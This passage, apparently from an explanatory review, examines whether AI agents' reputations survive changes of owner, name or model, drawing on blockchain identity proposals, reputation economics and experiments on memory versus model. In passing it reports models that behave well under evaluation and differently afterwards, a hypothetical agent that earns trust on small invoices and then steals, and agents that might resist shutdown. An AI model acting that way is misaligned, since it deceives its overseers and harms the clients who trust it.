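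Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, followed the first 10,000 agents on that network and recorded 1,961 changes of owner, involving 1,816 agents, in about two weeks. These were not necessarily sales of a reputation, since about 83% took place within roughly a day and a half of the first registration, when there was hardly any reputation to sell. Some platforms also register agents in bulk and pass them on to users. Xiong and colleagues describe an account on Base, associated with a platform called Nookplot, that transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens to separate addresses.

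A client can at least see such a transfer on the blockchain and discount the older ratings. A related Ethereum proposal, *ERC-8217*, would make that harder. It ties an agent's registration to another token, and whoever buys that token gains control of the agent. The sale doesn't change the ownership record in ERC-8004, so a client who checked only that record would miss it.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on the Ethereum Research forum, would stop owners from transferring an agent's identity. It gives each agent one "soulbound", or non-transferable, token and links the agent's ID numbers on different networks to it. The proposal's reason is that the buyer of an identity inherits trust that somebody else earned. Penalties also stay with the token, so removing the link to a network doesn't erase a penalty for the agent's conduct there.

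The proposal accepts that this rules out legitimate sales and makes it harder to hand an agent over to another operator. It may not prevent illegitimate sales, since an owner could sell the private key that controls the account and leave the token where it is. The numbering is also flawed, because the contract uses only the last seven digits of the account's address, which allows ten million numbers. Once about 3,700 agents had registered, there would be a roughly even chance that two of them had the same number.

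The argument against selling an identity applies equally to replacing the model. A new model inherits ratings it didn't earn, but the token stays the same. TAP's score combines the average rating, the number of ratings, the number of networks and any penalties. An agent with 1,024 ratings that average 99 out of 100 on one network would score 7,430 out of 10,000 both immediately before and immediately after an upgrade.

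A change of owner and a change of model therefore call for separate checks. If a buyer takes over the same model, notes and tools, the old error rate may still be a good forecast, but a different party now answers for mistakes and may soon change the set-up. If the company keeps the identifier but replaces the model, the same party answers for mistakes, but the old error rate may no longer predict new ones. How the chance to sell affects an owner's incentives is a question for the economics of reputation.

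### The AGTP identifier chain

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, makes the opposite choice about sales by giving an agent a new identifier when its owner changes. AGTP, the Agent Transfer Protocol, is a proposed way for agents to communicate. The document is an Internet-Draft, a type of working paper that the Internet Engineering Task Force hosts. It is an individual submission and has no standing as a standard. The latest version appears to be the third, numbered 02, which is dated 1 June 2026 and expires on 3 December 2026.

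The chain starts with a signed founding document for the agent. It uses four main identifiers:

- **The agent ID** is a hash of the founding document and lasts for the agent's working life.
- **The owner ID** refers to the person or organisation that answers for the agent, and it appears in the founding document.
- **The session ID** groups exchanges that share a context.
- **The task ID** groups requests that belong to one job, which may run across several sessions.

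Every request has to include the agent and owner IDs, while the session and task IDs are optional. Suppose a supplier's agent uses AGTP to send Ledger an invoice for $3,000:

1. The supplier's agent gives the request its own ID, so that both sides can refer to it later.
2. The company's approval software checks the payment and creates one ID for the evaluation and another for the decision to allow it.
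3. Ledger makes the payment, and its software assigns IDs to the action and the response.
4. The software puts these IDs into a record, together with Ledger's agent and owner IDs and the hash of Ledger's previous record. It then signs the whole record.
5. The hash of the signed record becomes its audit ID, which goes into Ledger's next record.

Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so if anyone later alters a record, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next record. An auditor can check each link from the newest record back to the first. This makes the history much harder to falsify than a log the company can edit. If the company renames Ledger to Quill and keeps its agent ID, Quill's first record will contain the hash of Ledger's last one.

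Hood's list of fields for the record covers who acted, who was responsible, and what request and decision led to the action, but not which model was running. An auditor could prove that agent 4127 paid an invoice twice but be unable to tell from the chain whether this happened before or after the model upgrade. Adding the model version to each signed record would fix that if the company reported it honestly.

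The agent ID is a hash of the founding document, so if that document included the model, every upgrade would create a new agent, as the strictest configuration view requires. If it included the display name, every renaming would also create a new agent. A stable identifier therefore depends on keeping both out of the founding document and recording them elsewhere, with dates.

Under Hood's scheme, the company could issue the $5,000 limit as a standing decision with an expiry date, and each payment record would point to that decision. An auditor could then see which permission Quill had relied on. But the draft doesn't specify what should trigger a fresh evaluation before the limit expires, so it leaves open whether a new model should suspend the limit.

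The chain that helps an auditor could also let an outsider with access to enough records reconstruct much of the company's business. Hood suggests that owners who want to keep their activities separate use several agent IDs under separate owner IDs. That protects privacy, but it also lets a company keep its bad record under one ID and look for new customers under another.

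## Can a reputation discipline an agent at all?

A company has little to fear from a bad record under one ID if it can look for customers under another. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that better identifiers wouldn't solve the problem. In their view, a reputation can discipline only someone who stays the same and minds losing it, and an AI agent is just a collection of replaceable parts. They would enforce rules before an agent acts instead of rating it afterwards.

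Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. People observe what a seller does and record their judgement of it under the seller's name. Others consult the record before offering more work, and the prospect of winning or losing that work influences what the seller does next. The loop has eight conditions: a lasting identity, fairly steady behaviour, repeated dealings, memory on both sides, conduct that others can observe, a seller who minds losing standing, difficulty in taking a new identity, and onlookers who learn from other people's punishments. Hu and colleagues trace all eight to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to copy.

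### The four missing properties

Agents fail these conditions, they argue, and so lack four properties that a reputation system is supposed to support. One is identifiability, meaning that a rating refers to the same thing from one encounter to the next. Most ID schemes name a container, such as a web address or a digital wallet, but the model, prompt, tools and memory inside it determine the behaviour. A dishonest owner could keep Ledger's name and ratings but switch to a cheaper model, or drop a bad name and start a fresh copy. An outsider could also train a model to imitate a well-rated agent and profit from the resemblance. The paper's title compares agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, who may have separate identity states with gaps in memory between them. Courts have never settled which state, if any, should be held responsible for what another did.

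Predictability fails if past conduct is a poor guide to future conduct. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a persona written into the prompt made a model's output up to six times as toxic, as well as models that behaved well under evaluation but differently afterwards. They conclude that an agent's score is systematically misleading, not just imprecise.

A misleading score damages credibility because people keep relying on it. An agent could check thousands of $1 invoices honestly in a few hours, collect perfect ratings, and then steal $50,000 from the first client who trusts it with a large account. Ratings may also shift blame from the operator to a score that nobody is responsible for, and make stricter controls seem unnecessary.

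The last property, rehabilitability, is the capacity to improve after punishment. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. Telling it in context that it has been punished may produce an apology, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. A memory file can preserve the lesson, though an owner can delete it and an attacker can insert false memories. Ledger's note about duplicate invoices still prevented double payments, so a correction can work even if the agent does not mind having made the mistake.

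The claim about punishment has some experimental support. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent received 54 of the study's 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But this agent's profile instructed it to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. The result shows that a sanction can fail when it leaves the agent's instructions unchanged, but it doesn't show that agents in general ignore sanctions.

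Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that the way language models work makes it hard to say where an agent begins and ends, or whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's. A model keeps no state between calls, its outputs vary at random, small changes in wording can alter them a great deal, and it interacts with the world only through text. Adding a memory doesn't solve this, because memory is "just another form of context" that the model may contradict. Two agents can also share a model and part of a memory store, which leaves it unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one.

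Perrier and Bennett want developers to test how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment, and they proposed such tests in a follow-up, *Agent Identity Evals* (2025). Hu and colleagues cite an identifiability score of 0.0 from that paper as evidence for their own view. But an agent could fail a test of identity and still pay 996 of 1,000 invoices correctly. Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that only performance matters, and reply that unstable identity becomes harmful in complex, high-stakes planning. The objection is stronger for Ledger, because its work is repetitive.

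### Predicting conduct and giving a reason to behave

A record can help people predict what an agent will do, and it can give someone a reason to behave well. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, makes a similar distinction. Buyers may believe that a seller *is* something, such as competent, or expect it to *do* something, such as deal honestly, because it would lose future business by cheating.

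A track record can help predict an agent's errors whether or not the agent cares about its rating, just as failure records help engineers predict when pumps will fail. Suppose an invoice agent is either good, with an error rate of 0.4%, or poor, with an error rate of 4%, and a supplier thinks the two equally likely. After 50 correct invoices, the chance that the agent is good rises to 0.996⁵⁰ ÷ (0.996⁵⁰ + 0.96⁵⁰), or about 86%. If one of the 50 was wrong, the chance is about 38%.

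Fixed weights are an advantage when a track record is used as a forecast, although Hu and colleagues count them against agents because punishment can't change them. A forecast works best when the chance of an error stays constant, and an unchanged model with unchanged tools may come closer to that than a clerk who gets tired. Unrecorded changes make the forecast less reliable. So does an agent that waits for a large payment before it misbehaves, which is a reason not to infer too much from small jobs.

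The sceptical argument is much stronger against the idea that a bad rating will deter the model from misbehaving. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that giving agents the motives they lack could backfire. An agent that valued its own money might put its interests ahead of its owner's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

Reputation can still influence a group of agents. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) cites work in which gossip and reputation-based filtering kept agents cooperating despite noisy feedback. Filtering can protect clients even if no agent learns from it, because clients avoid the bad agent. Hu and colleagues say that RepuNet, a similar system, succeeded because identities and configurations stayed fixed and nobody attacked it. Open networks may not meet these conditions, but a company can meet some of them inside its own systems.

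### Sanctions on the owner

The most direct reply to the sceptics is that only the model's owner needs to fear a bad reputation. The company behind Ledger chooses and tests the model, and it can lose customers or have to pay damages.

Hu and colleagues accept this for today's hosted services, whose operators are identifiable. They make a similar concession about corporations, which have no bodies but have shareholders who can lose money and executives who can go to prison. They expect the link to weaken as agents delegate to other agents, until the person at the top takes the blame for actions they barely understood or controlled. Eventually some agents may have no owner, either because they were abandoned and keep running or because they earn enough to pay for their own computing.

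Those cases limit the reply but don't defeat it. Ledger has an owner, and so do most agents that a company would consider upgrading. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents. In another of its studies, an operator did the cheating. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal to extend this accountability through "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that AIs run and humans own.

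As an alternative, they propose software that would tie an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. The software would also compare the agent's actions with a declared specification as they happen, and restrict or stop the agent if it deviates. Like Kadaboina, they leave open which changes should count.

A payment limit already works this way. The payment system refuses a $6,000 payment from Ledger whether or not the refusal matters to Ledger. But somebody had to choose the $5,000 limit. A limit of zero would make the agent useless, and choosing any higher figure requires a forecast of how Ledger will behave below it. Rules enforced in advance can therefore replace much of a reputation's deterrent effect, but the people who write them still need a record to predict from.

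### When honesty pays

Whether the owner has enough reason to behave depends on three amounts. Let *K* be the present value of the future business it expects under its current name. Let *R* be the present value of starting again under a new name, after all the costs of doing so. Let *G* be the extra profit from cheating once. If clients always find out, honesty pays when

*K* − *R* > *G*.

Suppose the company rents Ledger to other businesses for $10,000 a month. Careful checking costs it $4,000 a month, which leaves a profit of $6,000. The company could skip the checks for a month and keep the $4,000, but its clients would then leave. It values a dollar next month at 99 cents today, so its future profits are worth $6,000 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = $594,000.

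| Situation | *K* | *R* | *K* − *R* | *G* | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company can't return | $594,000 | $0 | $594,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| It can return next month for free, with as much business as before | $594,000 | $594,000 | $0 | $4,000 | No |
| Returning costs $5,000 | $594,000 | $589,050 | $4,950 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Returning costs $5,000, and the company can steal $50,000 from clients | $594,000 | $589,050 | $4,950 | $50,000 | No |

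When a new name is free, the company can earn the same $594,000 of future business under either name, so that business gives it no reason to stay honest. Cabral proves this more generally. A seller receives 1 for each sale, proper work costs *e*, and a payment of 1 next period is worth δ today. If buyers abandon a cheat for good, honesty is more profitable when δ > *e*. If the cheat can return under a new name at a cost of *A*, honesty is more profitable only when *A* > *e*/δ. In the example, returning would have to cost more than $4,000 ÷ 0.99, or about $4,040.

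The condition is harder to meet if clients don't always notice cheating. If they have a 50% chance of detecting it, the $4,950 loss in the third row becomes an expected loss of $2,475, and cheating pays again. A higher payment limit can have a similar effect by increasing what the owner could gain by cheating. A company deciding how much to trust another firm's agent should therefore ask what the owner would lose by cheating, as well as how often the agent makes mistakes.

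### Why a better reputation can be more tempting

A good reputation can increase the gain from cheating, because clients trust a well-rated agent with more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this effect. An agent's reputation has a score and a "maturity", which reflects how much recent evidence supports the score. Together they determine *v*, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent. In each period, the decision-maker either works honestly for a fee *f* per unit of business, or takes a share θ of everything entrusted to it and continues from a worse position.

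Without a security deposit, the temptation to cheat is

(θ − *f*)*v* − κ + β*V*(after cheating) − [β*V*(after honest work) − cost of quality].

Here κ is the direct cost of recovering after misconduct, β is the weight on next period's value, and *V* is the value of all future business from a given position. The decision-maker chooses the quality of work that maximizes the bracket. Cheating is profitable when the total is above zero. The comparison is the same as before, except that both the future business and the gain from cheating now grow with the reputation.

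When each job changes the reputation only slightly, temptation rises with reputation if θ(1 − β) > *f* and falls if θ(1 − β) < *f*. This is because one unit of business yields θ if the agent steals it now, and *f*/(1 − β) in fees over the whole future if the agent stays honest.

The baseline simulation uses θ = 0.7, *f* = 0.06 and κ = 0.05, and a new identity starts with 1% of the maximum volume. If β is 0.9, honesty is the better choice until the agent handles about 45% of the maximum volume, according to the formula for the limiting case in which reputation barely moves. Above that, cheating is better, and at full volume it is worth about 0.655, compared with 0.6 for honesty. If β is 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2 at full volume, and cheating is not the better choice at any level of reputation. A long record of good conduct could therefore reassure clients just as the temptation to cheat is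 strongest, but only if the decision-maker is impatient enough.

What happens to an agent after it cheats also matters. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that keeps its identity and takes a bad rating with one that has to start again. If a new rating counts for 10% of the score, one theft lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.81, whereas a forced restart lowers it to 0.01. Other things being equal, keeping the old identity makes cheating more attractive, because the agent keeps much of its good reputation. A permanent identifier therefore isn't enough if a serious offence has little effect on an average score.

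A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can help. In the same limiting case with β at 0.9, a deposit of 10% of volume that costs 3% per period to hold is enough to make honesty pay even at full volume. But honest agents also bear that cost, and in the model they put less effort into quality as the deposit grows. If holding the deposit is expensive enough, a larger one can even increase the busiest agents' temptation to cheat, although in the limiting case it never makes an honest agent cheat.

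These results are theoretical, and the parameter values don't come from market data. The model also assumes a decision-maker who plans ahead and maximises profit. That describes an owner better than it describes Ledger's language model, so the sceptics' point about fear doesn't undermine the results.

### Why newcomers must start with less trust

If using a new name must carry a penalty, honest newcomers bear it too. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows why this is hard to avoid. In its model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history of each name, but players can change names for free.

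When players can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, which leaves cheaters worse off. But if names can be changed freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and lose nothing, as long as others treat newcomers as well as veterans. The players could threaten to stop all cooperation after any offence, but then one malicious player or one accidental click would end it for everyone.

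The workable solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with veterans, who sometimes cheat them, until the newcomers have their own record. This makes an established name worth keeping. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

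An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude an honest newcomer with little money. Another proposal is to issue certificates that give each person one pseudonym per community. Cryptography would prevent even the issuer from telling which pseudonym belongs to whom. In a market for agents, the certificate would have to go to the owner, who could otherwise create a thousand agents and get a certificate for each.

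Cabral gives another reason for caution, separate from deterrence. Suppose half of all sellers are good and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. Each seller works for two periods and changes its name after a failure in the first. Bad sellers fail more often, so they use an average of 1.5 names each, compared with 1.1 for good sellers. The chance that a new name belongs to a good seller is therefore 1.1 ÷ (1.1 + 1.5), or about 42%, instead of 50%. Buyers should expect less of an unknown name than of the average seller.

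### Renaming, upgrading and selling an agent

These results apply to a renaming only if the old record doesn't carry over to the new name. If suppliers can see Ledger's record under the name Quill, the renaming hides nothing. If they can't, they have reason to suspect that Quill is a renamed agent with a bad record. Friedman and Resnick noted that eBay carried feedback over when a user changed names through the official process, but users could avoid this by registering again with a new email address.

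An upgrade under the old name creates the opposite problem, because the name stays while the model changes. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studied a similar case in which a firm's name is its only asset and clients can't see when it changes hands. Under those conditions, a market for names always exists, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. By analogy, if clients can't see a change of model, Ledger's good name doesn't guarantee that a good model is now using it.

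But the owner's incentive can survive the upgrade. A company that puts a new model behind the name Ledger risks the business that the name attracts. Cabral considers sellers who can launch a new product under either an old name or a new one. If good sellers always use the old name and bad ones do so only sometimes, the choice of name is evidence of quality. An agent's clients can similarly infer something about the company's confidence in the new model, but they can't infer the model's error rate, and a company that hasn't tested the model may be confident without reason.

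After an agent is sold, its past owner no longer controls its conduct. Even a buyer who keeps the same configuration may care less about the agent's name than the seller did, or may have bought the agent to exploit the trust attached to that name. Under ERC-8004, the ratings pass to the buyer.

The chance to sell a name could also keep its current owner honest. An owner who plans to retire has little future business to lose, and *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) starts from this problem. Friedman and Resnick describe a model by Tadelis in which the prospect of selling the name privately preserves the incentive to cooperate. For this to work, the price has to depend on conduct. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), name prices rise after a success and fall after a failure.

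But Filipovich (2000) found that trading names didn't improve outcomes in several model economies and could make them worse. The economics therefore doesn't justify a general ban on selling agents or a general right to sell their ratings. At a minimum, clients need to know about the sale, and the seller should remain responsible for what happened before it.

### Should bad records outlast good ones?

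Suppose Ledger had made 40 errors in 1,000 invoices, and the company had cut its limit from $5,000 to $500. The company gives untested agents a $1,000 limit. If an upgrade erases Ledger's record, Quill starts with twice the limit Ledger had the day before. The configuration reset that Hu and colleagues propose would have the same effect, unless the new evaluation kept the limit down.

There is a good case for letting bad records lapse along with good ones, since both describe the old configuration and the new model may have fixed the fault. An owner who can't improve a record by replacing a faulty model has less reason to replace it. Keeping only the errors also distorts the forecast. If five successive versions each made 4 errors in 1,000 invoices, and only the successes lapsed at each upgrade, the fifth version's record would show 20 errors in about 1,000 invoices, an apparent error rate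 of about 2% instead of 0.4%.

Permanent exclusion can also prevent people from finding out whether an agent has improved. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a shared rating service for agents and tools. In one simulation, agents refused to use peers with low scores, so Cairn received hardly any new evidence about those peers. Its F1 score for detecting liars, which reflects both missed liars and false alarms, was 0.07, compared with 1.00 when agents chose peers at random.

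One reason to keep a bad record after a configuration change is that the owner chooses when to make the change. Only a company with a bad record gains by changing the configuration to escape it, so a change soon after a run of errors is weak evidence that the company meant to do so. The cause of the errors may also have survived the change, because Quill could inherit a bad payment rule or a careless owner.

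In Cairn, good and bad ratings both lose half their weight every three days, so less than 0.1% remains after 30 days. In simulations, agents that turned bad lost most of their work, came back into use as their ratings faded, and had to be caught again. *The Agent Economy* (2026) instead proposes "negative credentials", cryptographic statements of misconduct with lasting consequences for an agent's reputation. These would deter an owner only if they carried over to the owner's next agent.

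The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of the record. In a forecast, successes and errors from the same configuration should count equally, and both should count less if the configuration changes. In setting permissions, errors can keep more weight than successes after a change, because the owner shouldn't gain from an untested change. A simple rule is to start the changed agent at the lower of its old limit and the limit for newcomers. The good Ledger's limit would fall from $5,000 to $1,000 on upgrade, while the bad Ledger's would stay at $500. Either could then earn a higher limit by passing tests on invoices it hadn't seen.

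This rule burdens honest owners because others might be dishonest, as happens to Friedman and Resnick's newcomers. Fast testing would reduce that burden but not remove it. It also matters who caused the bad record. If the old model misread a certain kind of invoice, and tests show that the new one doesn't, those errors should stop counting against Quill. If the company knew about the errors and hid them from suppliers, the record of that should stay with the company even after it changes models.

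## Does behaviour follow the memory or the model?

Starting a changed agent at a cautious limit makes sense while nobody knows how the new model will behave with the old notes. If agents with the same notes act alike whatever model runs them, the company can give Quill most of Ledger's trust level on the first day, but if behaviour comes mainly from the model, Ledger's 1,000 invoices are weak evidence about Quill.

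Experiments can separate the effects of the memory and the model by changing one and holding the other fixed. Some researchers load the same external state into different models. Others keep the model and swap the memory or the role description. A few have one model continue from text that another model wrote, which is closer to what happens when an agent's model is upgraded.

### The same external state in different models

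Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They write an agent as A = (M, Σ, P), where M is the model, Σ is the external state, and P is the interaction protocol (the task, the prompt format and the scenario). A model transition replaces M and leaves Σ and P unchanged. They count a change in behaviour as "identity drift" only if it exceeds the difference between two separate runs of the same agent.

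For comparison, the researchers ran every agent a second time with nothing changed, which they call a reload. They needed this because a model's outputs vary at random. If Ledger gets 996 of 1,000 invoices right one month and 993 the next on the same model, a score of 993 after an upgrade isn't evidence that the upgrade had any effect.

The scenarios came from PACT, a benchmark of workplace compliance under pressure. Kang and colleagues took one scenario from each of 12 regulated fields and combined it with four levels of pressure: none, urgency, a manager's insistence, and an argument that the rule is illegitimate. Each combination came in two versions, one with the rules alone and one with an explicit order to comply, which makes 96 items. Three models with downloadable weights (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) answered every item five times in each of four conditions:

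- **Baseline:** the agent has its external state.
- **Reload:** the same agent starts again in a fresh session.
- **Naked:** the agent loses its persona and memory.
- **Anchored:** the agent also reads that its identity has survived a recent update.

That comes to 5,760 runs. The persona described an assistant for whom rules are non-negotiable, and the memory contained records of three times the agent had resisted pressure to cut a corner. In each run, the agent explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, chose an option in the scenario, and then faced someone who challenged its choice. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the agent's final position complied with the rules.

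The table shows final compliance, with 95% confidence intervals for the effect of the external state. The "naked" rates for GLM and DeepSeek were calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Baseline | Change on reload | Naked | Effect of external state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 93.8% | −0.5 points | 94.0% | −0.2 points (−2.9 to +2.3) |
| Gemma | 97.1% | −0.8 points | 91.2% | +5.8 points (+3.3 to +8.7) |
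| DeepSeek | 94.5% | +0.2 points | 93.3% | +1.2 points (−2.1 to +4.8) |

Two of the three possible model swaps produced drift beyond the reload variation. GLM and Gemma differed by 3.3 percentage points, and Gemma and DeepSeek by 2.5. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, which was not significant.

The violation rates are 2.9% for Gemma and 6.2% for GLM, so an owner who moved this agent from Gemma to GLM would roughly double its violations. The gaps look small in the compliance rates because all three agents usually complied.

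The persona and memories clearly helped only Gemma, which went from the least compliant model to the most compliant. They didn't make the three models more alike, since the gap between the most and least compliant was 2.8 points without them and 3.3 with them. Gemma gained most, 10 points, when someone attacked the legitimacy of the rule. Kang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's memories of resisting pressure may have helped there, but the 10-point figure is based on 120 runs in each condition.

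The naked agents still had the rules in their prompts, so the experiment measures what a persona and three memories add to written rules. GLM's result therefore doesn't mean that GLM ignores external state in general. If Ledger's standing rules tell it to phone a supplier before changing a bank account, a new model might follow that rule even if the rest of the notes don't affect its behaviour.

Kang and colleagues also asked whether each new model behaved more like the agent it replaced or more like itself without the external state. The answer varied with the pair. When Gemma replaced GLM, its rate of 97.1% was 3.3 points from GLM's baseline and 5.9 from its own rate without the state, so the state seems to have had more influence. When GLM replaced Gemma, its rate of 93.8% was 3.3 points from Gemma's baseline and 0.2 from its own rate without the state, so the model seems to have had more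 influence. The test is rough because all six rates lie between 91% and 98%, where two can easily be close by coincidence.

### How much the drift figures can bear

GLM and DeepSeek may still differ, even though the difference measured between them was not significant. The confidence interval runs from −1.8 to +3.5 points, so the true gap could be larger than the 3.3 points that counted as drift between GLM and Gemma. Each baseline rests on 480 runs, but researchers would need about 9,700 independent runs per model to have an 80% chance of showing that two models with violation rates near 6% differ by less than one point.

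Models with similar rates can also make different mistakes. One might give in to managers and another to deadlines, yet both could comply 94% of the time. A company that replaced one with the other would see the same rate but have different failures to guard against.

Kang and colleagues report at least 24 comparisons across model pairs, reloads, external state, anchoring and types of pressure, but they did not correct for multiple comparisons. With 95% intervals, about one would look significant by chance even if nothing differed. The interval for Gemma and DeepSeek starts at 0.1 points, so a correction would probably remove that result. The result for GLM and Gemma is borderline. A correction is much less likely to remove the effect of external state on Gemma.

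A more basic limit is that no tested model wrote the memory. The researchers gave every model the same three entries, so they tested how models respond to a fixed text. Ledger's notes come from its old model and may contain shorthand that the new one misreads. Using a shared text also makes the measured drift between two models the same size in both directions. Kang and colleagues point out that memory accumulated by a particular model might transfer better one way than the other. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) examines the separate problem of how accurately a new model recalls its predecessor's notes.

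Results also vary widely within a single model family. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao installed sixteen fictional identities in agents that ran on three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol) with the same harness. The identities came in pairs with opposing priorities, and both members of a pair faced the same decision. The right choice for one was wrong for the other, so an agent couldn't pass by always giving a sensible default answer.

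On one set of eight identities, Luna chose correctly for both members of a pair 79% of the time, Terra 36% and Sol 93%. On another set the figures were 79%, 36% and 96%. A simple text check scored the chosen options, so the results don't depend on another model's grading. Each agent answered each question once, and each set had only four pairs, but the gap between Terra and Sol is large. A newer or cheaper model from the same company may therefore apply an agent's written priorities much less reliably.

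### The same model with a different past

Memory can also change behaviour a great deal when the model stays the same. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world in which 50 agents with no assigned goals post, exchange messages and write their own notes. The transplant experiments all used one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with its weights and serving software fixed in advance, so a change of model can't explain the results.

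In a separate copy of this world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and let it build up its own memory. They then put that memory into twenty ordinary agents without changing their personas. They also paired the authoritarian persona with each ordinary agent's memory. Every combination completed 40 tasks, and the researchers used the results to calculate 105 measures of personality and behaviour.

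They summarised the measures as a distance from the average ordinary agent. Ordinary agents scored 0.19 and the authoritarian agent 0.90. An ordinary persona with the authoritarian memory scored 0.60, and the authoritarian persona with an ordinary memory scored 0.57. Either the memory or the persona alone therefore moved an agent more than halfway from the ordinary score to the authoritarian one. Memory had a slightly larger effect.

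The researchers also restarted the live world after swapping two agents' pasts. This time they moved the conversation history along with the memory.

| Memory and history | Persona | Actions in 24 hours | Items read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 | 52 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 4 | 9 |

The authoritarian agent had already gone silent before the swap, and the ordinary agent that received its past went silent too. In all 45 of the recipient's turns, its written reasoning resembled the donor's more than its own. But the persona still mattered, since an agent with the ordinary past took 49 actions under one persona and only 4 under the other.

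The effect is clearer in a swap between two busier agents. One of them addressed 53 messages to particular agents in a day when it had its own past, and 1,148 when it had the other's. Of those 1,148 messages, 37% went to the other agent's former regular contacts.

These effects are large, but the setting favours large effects. Agents without goals have little except their text to guide them, whereas an invoice has a right answer and Ledger needs some skill to find it. The twenty transplants also all came from one extreme donor, and the live swaps can't separate the effect of the notes from that of the conversation history. After an upgrade under Zhao and Zhao's protocol, Quill would receive the notes without the old conversation.

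The same study suggests that the model can affect behaviour so much that the persona alone is a poor guide to it. Alisch and colleagues gave the ordinary personas to agents on other models and counted how many of the other 49 agents each one stayed in regular contact with. The average was 3.2 on Qwen and 2.6 on Llama 4 Scout, but 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. GLM and Gemini each ran in only one world, but most network measures were stable across the ten Qwen worlds, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 3 and 39.

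### Restoring an old role description

If memory shapes behaviour, rewriting an agent's role may not be enough to change what it does. Tallam (2026) tested this in *Layered Mutability* with an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's original role was to give careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced that role description with one under which the agent was to give short, decisive answers with few caveats. While the new description was in use, users repeatedly praised speed and confidence, and the agent could save these exchanges to memory. Tallam then restored the original description and left the memory in place.

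The agent advised on five ambiguous problems, including a suspicious payment, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 with the edited description and the memory, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that survived was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The agent may have been using its notes as intended, since they recorded what users wanted. The result is still a warning for anyone who renames an agent and rewrites its role at the same time. If Ledger's notes favour fast payment and the company tells Quill to be cautious, the notes will conflict with that instruction, and the agent may follow the notes. But the 68% figure is unlikely to hold elsewhere, because it comes from five tasks, one small model and one judge.

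Tallam repeated the design on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 with ten tasks. This pilot measured the distance between embeddings of the answers instead of using a judge's scores. On GPT-4o-mini, the answers after the restoration were still on average about 78% as far from the original ones as they had been under the edited description with memory. On Claude, the figure was about 80%.

This is much weaker evidence, though it looks like a successful replication. The memory was now 50 general technical questions and answers that the agent hadn't written and that had nothing to do with being decisive. On GPT-4o-mini, editing the description alone moved the agent's answers by 0.153, while adding the irrelevant memory and keeping the original description moved them by 0.149. The simplest explanation is that any large addition to the context changes an answer's wording. Tallam acknowledges that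 the pilot can't distinguish this from a lasting effect of memory.

The pilot also lacks an equivalent of Kang and colleagues' reload. Tallam compared each original answer with itself, which gives a distance of zero by definition. Two fresh answers to the same prompt would probably have differed somewhat, and without a measure of that difference, nobody can tell how much of the remaining distance was ordinary variation.

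*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) traces an incident to a harness that loaded an agent's persona only on the first turn. On later turns, the agent still had the conversation history but mostly spoke as the underlying model. This is compatible with Alisch and colleagues' result, because their agents always had some persona in the prompt. An owner who sees odd behaviour after an upgrade should check that the harness still loads every file before attributing the behaviour to the new model.

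### When one model continues another's work

In an upgrade, unlike in the experiments so far, the new model inherits text the old model wrote. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested this with nine models. One model wrote every turn of a conversation except the last, and another wrote the last. The researchers compared the result with a conversation that the final model had written entirely by itself. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of different models, with 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

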